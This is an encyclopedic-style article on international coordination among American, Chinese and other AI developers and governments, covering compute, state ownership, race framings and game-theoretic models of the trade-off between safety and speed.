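# International coordination of competing company and state-backed AI projects

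## Who is building advanced AI, and what coordination means

Advanced AI is general-purpose artificial intelligence at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A few dozen competing companies build it, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and governments support many of them with money, chips or orders. People inside these companies, as well as their critics, worry that competition makes the technology more dangerous, because a developer that stops to test a system can fall behind one that does not. Coordination is any arrangement by which competitors adjust their actions to one another's, from a warning about a security flaw to a halt that everyone observes. International coordination involves both companies, which do most of the building, and states, which make the treaties.

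### The competitors

The United States has few frontier developers, meaning organisations that train advanced AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies that began as AI laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four technology giants that moved into AI later (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). Gul thinks only OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) really compete at the frontier. 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, an August 2026 Chinese profile of American AI leaders, reports that xAI merged with SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk also runs.

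Which developer leads depends on the measure. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, reported that in the first week of November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 points on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. Google was also first on Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. By the third week of November, Google's models held the top three places on Arena, with Meta fourth and Anthropic's newest model seventh, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table on a Chinese news portal. These votes measure what users like, not ability, and Souissi found that OpenAI's models do better on standardised tests than with voters.

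Ranking developers by compute, the computing power they use to train and run AI, gives another order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Estimated compute, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
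| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that ranking the two is close to guessing. How much these rivals depend on each other is clearer. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, including Google, while SpaceX rents some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google. Several competitors could therefore slow another down by declining to renew a contract.

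China has more competing developers. The ones familiar abroad are DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University. Gul calls these minor players compared with Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others that maintain their own model families. Companies from other industries are also entering the field. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026. By the end of that month it was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

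Chinese developers trail American ones on general measures. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, and the best Chinese model on Arena, an earlier Kimi, ranked 22nd. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the potential lag at up to nine months. Coordination depends on the number of developers as well as their rank. An agreement among three or four American companies would cover most of the American frontier. A Chinese agreement would need dozens of signatories and would still miss the next company to enter the field as Meituan did, unless the government in Beijing imposed it on all developers at once.

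No developer in Europe or the Gulf states is contending for the lead in late 2026. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer, and the European Union spends mainly on public computing centres that companies and universities can use. In the Gulf, the governments are the builders. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a company called Humain in 2025. The Gulf's influence in an agreement would probably come less from its models than from its money, its energy and the data centres that foreign developers want to build there.

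### How states back projects

There was little visible government involvement in this field a decade ago. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to list every project in the world that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. It found 45 projects in 30 countries, most of them in corporations or universities and few with military connections. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, since a recount for 2017 using the new data gave 70 projects in 36 countries.

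About half of the 72 projects belonged to private corporations. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research. Five were based in China, and another six operated in both China and the United States. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and suggested that governments might matter mainly as regulators of private work rather than as drivers of it. They relied on published information and searched mostly in English, so they could have missed a secret programme or an obscure Chinese one. Their count is also dated, since it predates both Anthropic and DeepSeek.

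The suggestion about governments is more outdated than the counts. A state-backed project is one that a government owns, funds, equips or directs, even if a private company runs it. By 2026, examples are easy to find.

Ownership is the most direct form, and DeepSeek shows that a small holding can carry unusual rights. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported the terms of its fundraising in October 2026, and 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed them in Chinese. Investors in the first round had to put their money into an entity held by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and give up their votes. The one exception was China's national AI investment fund, which invested 1 billion yuan. The internet company Tencent got no vote, although it invested ten times as much.

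The American government has no comparable position in an AI developer, though it has considered one. It already held stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in IBM when President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that making the public a partner in the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half. No legal mechanism for such a stake existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% holding in each leading company, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

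States also supply money without asking for control. In DeepSeek's second round, state investors provided about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan raised (about $15.8 billion), up from 2% in the first. The whole round bought 17.3% of the company, so the state investors' part bought a little under 5%. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), registration records list the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom beside Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The pattern extends well beyond DeepSeek. In *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, Chen (2026) traces how state funds have reshaped Chinese technology investment.

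A third kind of help is with chips and energy, where the American government is active. In July 2025 its Department of Energy named four federal sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where private companies could build AI data centres and the power plants to run them. Military contracts bring companies money and a demanding customer. The Department of Defense announced agreements that same month with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each.

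Governments can direct companies by law without funding them. China's National Intelligence Law requires every organisation in the country to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others.

Few advanced AI projects are purely private or purely public. DeepSeek is a founder-controlled company with a state fund among its shareholders. OpenAI is a private company that has sold to the military, and its chief executive has discussed giving the government equity. Such ties can both help and hinder coordination. A government that holds voting shares in a project, buys from it or supplies its power has ways to restrain it without passing a law, but also has an interest in that project winning.

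### How an advanced model is made

A developer first gathers tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centres that it owns or rents. It also collects training data, made up of text, computer code, images and, increasingly, practice tasks whose answers a machine can check. Training then takes weeks or months. In the first stage, software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text. In the second stage, the developer rewards good answers and completed tasks. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking, and for behaviour that goes against instructions. Finally, the developer releases the model, either as a service that runs on its own machines or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

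Outsiders can control some of these steps much more easily than others. Chips are the most promising target because they are physical objects, few firms can make the best ones, and ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government can license the sale of chips, and a cloud company can refuse to rent them out. Data is much harder to control because it is easy to copy and has many suppliers, although copyright and privacy law restrict its use.

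During training, a regulator can require notice of any run above a certain size, such as 10^26 operations. It can also require embedded evaluators, who are outside safety experts working inside the company with access like that of employees. Outsiders can also test the model, but if they see it only shortly before release, the developer may already have been using it internally for months. After release, a company that runs its model as a service can withdraw it or cut off a user, but nobody can recall published weights. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 1.56 terabytes, are already free to download.

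### Degrees of coordination

Sharing warnings requires the least of competitors. One developer or government tells the others about an accident, an attack or a flaw that they may have too. The sender may be embarrassed and perhaps reveal a clue to its own weaknesses, but it gives up little else, and every party stays free to build what it likes.

Common testing standards require more from the parties, who agree on which dangers to test for, how to measure them and perhaps what result should block a release. This takes time and obliges developers to show outsiders things they would rather keep private. Developers are still free to improve their models as fast as they can, provided each one passes.

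With pacing, the parties give up some of that speed by deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without stopping development. They need a quantity to limit, such as a score on a set of tests or an input like training compute, and each candidate has gaps that engineers could exploit. They also need verification, a way to check whether the others are keeping the agreement, because a party that cheats gains a lead over those that comply.

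A halt goes further than pacing and stops development beyond an agreed point. It requires the parties to give up more, but it is simpler in one respect. Any large training run would be a breach, so the parties would not have to agree on how fast development may go. They would instead have to agree on what would justify resuming it.

A joint project requires the most of its members, at least if it replaces their separate projects. Rivals would pool chips and researchers in one programme and have to decide who directs it, who may use what it builds and what happens to a member that leaves. The ranking is rough here, because a small shared laboratory for safety research would require far less than a halt.

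Coordination can vary separately in how many parties take part and in how much they promise. The proposal that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in September 2026 would increase both in three steps, which Cheng (2026) describes in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. First, companies would bring in outside evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would work with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", to make the effort global. Chinese developers would therefore join last, after their strongest competitors had agreed among themselves how fast to go.

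### How international obligations reach companies

A treaty binds the states that join it. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek cannot join one, so an agreement between governments reaches them mainly through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to forbid everyone on its territory from making chemical weapons and to back the ban with criminal penalties. The United States ratified the convention in 1997, and Congress passed a law to carry it out the following year. American chemical companies must obey that law, which also requires them to admit international inspectors.

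An AI agreement could fail at any stage of implementation. A legislature may never pass the necessary law, or may pass it but leave the responsible agency without the staff to enforce it. A developer may also rent chips in a country that never joined, so states that host large data centres matter even if they build no leading model.

A government that holds votes in a company, or buys much of what it makes, can sometimes press it to comply without waiting for a statute. It is harder to establish that the state is legally responsible for what the company does. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for a company's conduct when the company acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, and ownership alone does not meet that test. The national fund's holding in DeepSeek would therefore not make a breach by DeepSeek a breach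 by China. China would be at fault if it had ordered the conduct, or if it had promised to prevent it and had not tried.

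## In what sense the competition is a race

What a government will agree to depends partly on what it thinks it is competing for. A government that wants customers for its companies can accept a delay, but one that expects whoever finishes first to gain permanent control would refuse it. People call both contests a race. In the strict sense, competitors race when they give up safety to gain speed because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that being first or ahead matters that much.

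Four descriptions of the competition are common, and they differ in the prize.

| Description | Prize | Finish line | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contest | Customers and revenue | None, since customers can switch | Developers keep paying for a lead that sales could never repay |
| Arms race | Military superiority over a rival | None, since each side answers the other's gains | Armed forces choose AI systems without regard to what rivals have |
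| Sprint | A decisive and lasting advantage | The first superintelligence | Rivals keep catching up soon after each breakthrough |
| Adoption contest | Wealth and influence from using AI widely | None | The country with the best models pulls ahead although it uses them less |

The competition can be a race in more than one sense at once. A sales manager at OpenAI is in a commercial contest even if the company's leaders think they are in a sprint. Commercial leads can be narrow, such as Google's one-point lead over Anthropic in November 2026.

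The term "arms race" describes only part of the competition. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon, and predicts many arms races over particular uses instead of one between the United States and China. A critique in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, adds that military AI is a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no endpoint. But the competition does involve the mutual fear typical of arms races. According to *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Zhang and Du, 2026), Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears falling further behind.

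### What Washington wants to win

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that it must win as it won the space race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* takes this to mean a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. But the plan describes the prize more loosely, arguing that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. No event comparable to the Moon landing, which ended the space race, marks the point when an ecosystem is large enough.

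Much of the plan describes a contest to adopt AI. It identifies the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations and in sectors such as healthcare, rather than a shortage of models. It also recommends that defence and intelligence agencies regularly compare AI adoption by the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as an outcome in which "the world runs on the American technology stack". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article, contrasts this with the view of important officials under President Biden, who had come to think that AGI was close and that whichever country reached it first would dominate permanently. The two views lead to opposite policies on selling chips to China. Under Sacks's definition, sales can be a success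 because they spread American technology, but if the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, each sale helps China compete for it.

Later American statements sound more like a sprint. In November 2025 the White House compared its Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science, in scale to the Manhattan Project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration touts Genesis Mission to try and win the AI race*. The following month, the White House promised "dominance across many domains" in an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". In the same speech he presented beating China as an existential necessity, according to Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*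 (2026).

The new American vocabulary makes such statements harder to interpret. A week after the speech, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. In its older sense, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force" in October to keep America in the lead, but its name alone did not commit anyone to building such a system.

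### What Beijing's plans aim at

In a 2017 plan, China set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which did much to start American talk of a race. Its later plans put more weight on using AI. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and ease the effects of an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only in a commitment to "explore development paths" towards it. The state's main economic planning body compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

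These texts support Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first while American companies pursue superintelligence. An article in Transformer reaches the same conclusion, but it draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two are not independent. Public plans are also weak evidence of secret intentions, because a government attempting a sprint would have reasons not to announce it.

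Spending is better evidence. Transformer found no concerted effort in Beijing to centralise compute, as a state project to build AGI at the largest scale would need to do. It also noted that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had raised roughly $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Other spending in 2026 is harder to classify. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), published on a small trade site, reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Hart puts planned national investment at $532 billion over five years, with a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. If the target refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals the capacity of nearly 10 million Nvidia H100 chips. Five American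 developers together were using the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025. China's chips could run hospital software or train a single enormous model. A sprint would become much more likely if Beijing assigned a large share of them to one or two developers.

### The gap in compute and in models

China would start a sprint with far less compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings, then calculated how much heat the units could remove. From this they estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts for the servers in four buildings, three of which were already operating. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which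 chips were inside.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee. The ends of the range would give about 3% and 12%, so Horinger is much smaller even on the highest figure. The paper projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

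One pair of sites cannot represent two countries, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China does much better in the national comparison in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), with over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity against 56 in the United States. But those figures measure electrical power, and they include data centres that do ordinary computing. Electricity is China's one advantage, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Tian and Wen, 2026).

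The shortage is in chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Smuggling would not easily close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia even if it obtained ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) as its domestic suppliers provide in 2028.

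The gap between models is smaller than these numbers suggest. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that the American lead is about nine months, up from three to six months recently. These figures are rough because they convert test scores into time. Still, Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier with a fraction of the hardware. According to Parekh, they were helped by smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, which they used to train their own. In November 2026 the American government and companies moved to cut off all three. The idea of a sprint that one side can win will gain support if the lead then grows to several years, and will look weaker if the lead stays under a year.

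### Why the first to superintelligence might win everything

The case for a sprint is clearest in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. The case for a sprint needs at least six assumptions about decisive advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that people usually debate whether a race exists and leave these assumptions in the background.

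1. Developers can build superintelligence soon enough for today's governments to plan around it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Others, including many who reject the rest of the argument, expect capabilities to keep rising quickly.

2. A small lead grows into a large one. The proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A developer nine months ahead would then use those months to move years ahead. If research instead continues to depend on slow experiments or human judgement, the lead grows much less.

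3. Rivals cannot copy the leader's work in time. The record so far is against this, since competitors imitate AI methods quickly. The Lawfare critique goes further and argues that racing ahead often speeds up the competitors. A leader that kept its best models secret could leak less, at the price of the revenue from selling them.

4. The leader can turn intellectual superiority into power before others respond. Designs for weapons still need factories, materials and tests. Cyberattacks need much less, so they are the more plausible route. But a rival with nuclear submarines could retaliate unless the leader had found a way to disable nearly all of them. *Against racing to AGI* likewise doubts that winning would allow complete domination of the losers.

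5. The advantage lasts. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and did not use those four years to prevent a rival from arming. A superintelligence might help its owner to do what American leaders then could not or would not do, but the lead itself would not guarantee it.

6. The winner controls what it has built. If people can no longer correct or stop the system, the country that built it has won nothing.

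Each step depends on the ones before it, so someone who gives every step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 12%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the argument can be doubtful and still influential, because a government would be reckless to ignore a warning of a 12% chance of permanent subordination.

It does not follow that racing is the right response. To reach that conclusion, advocates of racing usually add that China would race whatever the United States did, so restraint would gain nothing. China's plans and spending in 2026 show that it wants strong AI and much more compute. That is consistent with a sprint, but it does not establish that China would sprint regardless of what the United States did.

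### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe the prize differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than models do. In their example, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients would benefit sooner only if regulators and researchers found faster ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative without being a separate species of mind.

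On this account, a nine-month lead in models is of little value to a country whose hospitals and ministries take five years to adopt them. This fits the Action Plan's treatment of slow adoption as a problem and the aims of the AI+ Initiative. It also means a country would lose less by slowing its frontier developers, because it could still gain for years from models it already had.

The account is less convincing where few organisations have to change. An intelligence agency can use a new hacking tool long before a health service has rewritten its procedures. Recursive self-improvement would also happen inside a handful of companies that are eager to adopt their own products. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and have begun to test it. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They see a widening gap between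 AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This is evidence against an imminent runaway lead, but the test covered only particular models, and the group plans to repeat it as models improve.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) criticised race rhetoric in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, but wrote that it reflected "real shifts in strategy", as companies competed for scarce researchers and states such as China announced ambitious goals. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one, and warned that developers might cut corners on safety or that conflict might become more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the idea of a US–China race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

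Paraná (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, explains how that could happen. If each side assumes that any restraint will let the other move ahead, speeding up looks rational to both. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese progress then convinces Washington that it needs tighter restrictions, so the competition can escalate without either side wanting it to. The essay appeared in *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state magazine, as signed opinion, not policy. China is behind in chips and subject to American controls, so it would gain from persuading Americans to stop racing. This is a reason to be cautious about the source, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

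American companies have the opposite interest. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding; one official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". These episodes show that the claim of a race is useful to those who make it, but it can still be true. The measured gap between the countries is better evidence of whether it is.

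There is some evidence that the rhetoric and the policies built on it provoke a response. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but the effect on chips is broader. Hart reports that American controls have led Chinese buyers to avoid American chips even when they could get licences, while Huawei has become central to China's AI industry. Chinese self-reliance is therefore at least partly a reaction to American policy. Chip purchases do not show whether Chinese developers have also given up safety to gain speed, as a race in the strict sense requires.

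## What models and simulations say about racing and safety

Whether competitors give up safety to gain speed depends on how close the race is, how much they fear each other's success and what they know about each other. Researchers explore these conditions with role-playing games and with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both methods simplify the world, so they can show how the conditions interact but not how likely a real disaster is.

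### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI, and later work has extended the model in several ways. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

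A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the runner-up trails the leader by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by undercutting if

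s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e).

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without letting the runner-up overtake it, and safety cannot exceed 1, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The leader is equally far ahead in all three cases, but the risk changes because a more hostile runner-up will gamble more to stop the leader from winning. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore recommend reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects. A credible promise that the winner will not harm the losers should have a similar effect, since it makes losing less frightening.

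The average risk depends on the average lead. If the capabilities of n teams fall at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the mean lead is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average risk is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. The paper's general formula gives the same answers.

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer together. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly shows that dividing an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

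The high percentages depend on how much the model assumes teams gain by cutting corners. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, talent and chips matter more relative to corner-cutting, and the average risk for two hostile teams falls from 67% to 42%. Nobody has measured how much corner-cutting matters relative to capability for real developers, or how much they would mind a rival's success. The model also assumes that precautions only hold a team back, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell.

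### When knowing a rival's position adds danger

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is about information. The table gives the average risk for two teams when e = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
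| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, a team takes large risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even a very strong leader cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind. This makes a reckless winner more likely, because a close rival is more common than a field of weak teams.

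Even in the original model, secrecy can increase the risk when enmity is lower and corner-cutting matters more. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk for two teams is 78% if each knows only its own position and 67% if positions are public.

It looks even weaker when luck helps decide the winner. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives each team a probability of winning instead of assuming that the highest score always wins. "Decisiveness" is how strongly that probability depends on the scores. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 5, and 99% of the time at 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the earlier formula, min(1, Δ/e).

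More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly raises a team's chance of winning. In the paper's main example, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. Below that, cutting corners helps so little that close rivals stop doing it, and teams that know they are far behind stop trying to catch up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the 1950s, which shows the danger of uncertainty about a rival. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, apparently hoping that the United States would concede. American planners believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This case does not test the model, because the researchers chose it as an illustration.

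AI developers in 2026 can see from public rankings how close they are to each other. In the model, this is dangerous only if a small lead decides the race. So far, small leads have not done so, because rivals keep catching up. If developers believed that recursive self-improvement was about to begin, the race would seem far more decisive to them, and they might cut precautions even if they were wrong.

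In a version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where the losing team's tests can also contribute to a disaster, both teams invest less in safety, because each bears a larger share of the burden of its own precautions than of the benefits. This version is closer to AI development, where several companies train and deploy powerful systems at once.

A large lead can reduce or increase risk, depending on how hostile the competitors are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a large lead lets the leader be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a laggard will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result by the same group, in which a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is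 high. A bigger American lead might therefore give American developers more time for safety while making a hostile rival more desperate.

All these races end with a single winner, and the teams cannot make deals along the way. When teams can make deals, secrecy creates another problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep pacing themselves, because neither can tell whether the other has sped up.

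### How safety research and regulation can backfire

Even if researchers find an inexpensive way to make AI systems safer and share it with every developer, risk may not fall. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which developers trade safety against performance. A breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but competitors may then push performance further to beat each other, because doing so is less risky than before.

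In a hypothetical example, a safety breakthrough might cut the risk of a system with a performance score of 10 from 20% to 5%. If competition then drives every developer to a score of 13, where the risk is 20% again, the higher performance cancels the whole safety gain. Drivers who go faster because they wear seat belts behave similarly, but competition makes the effect stronger.

New safety methods still reduce risk if developers cannot easily raise performance any further. A reckless company may already be at that limit, and then the methods reduce its risk directly. A fairly careful company has room to speed up, so small safety improvements may reduce its risk very little. The model leaves out that safety research itself could raise the limit. Still, it gives a reason to combine such research with an agreement on speed or acceptable risk.

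Rules against corner-cutting can also have unwanted effects. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever habits are most successful. Those who skip precautions work v times as fast as careful developers, but face a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains.

In a short race, the prize may be much larger than the income earned along the way. If all the developers cut corners, they reach the prize v times as fast, but each loses its gains with probability p. As a group, they do better by being careful when v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v.

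It takes a larger risk to deter individual developers. A corner-cutter takes the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it when the rival also cuts corners. A careful developer gets half against another careful one and nothing against a corner-cutter. If both kinds of rival are equally common, a corner-cutter wins three times as much on average, before counting the extra speed and risk. With those included, careful development spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3v), where p is the risk from cutting corners and v is the speed of corner-cutters relative to careful developers. If corner-cutters are 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones of risk.

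| Risk of a setback (p) | Best for the developers as a group | What they end up doing | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | Cutting corners | Harmful, because it delays benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Being careful | Cutting corners | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Being careful | Being careful | None |

When the prize is distant, steady income matters more and careful habits do much better, although under some conditions the model's results support encouraging more risk.

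The top row should not reassure anyone about advanced AI, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff among developers. They get the same zones when a setback spreads to other competitors, but that still leaves out people outside the race. A company testing its own product might reasonably accept a 30% chance of failure, but that would be a terrible gamble if failure meant a loss of control that harmed everyone.

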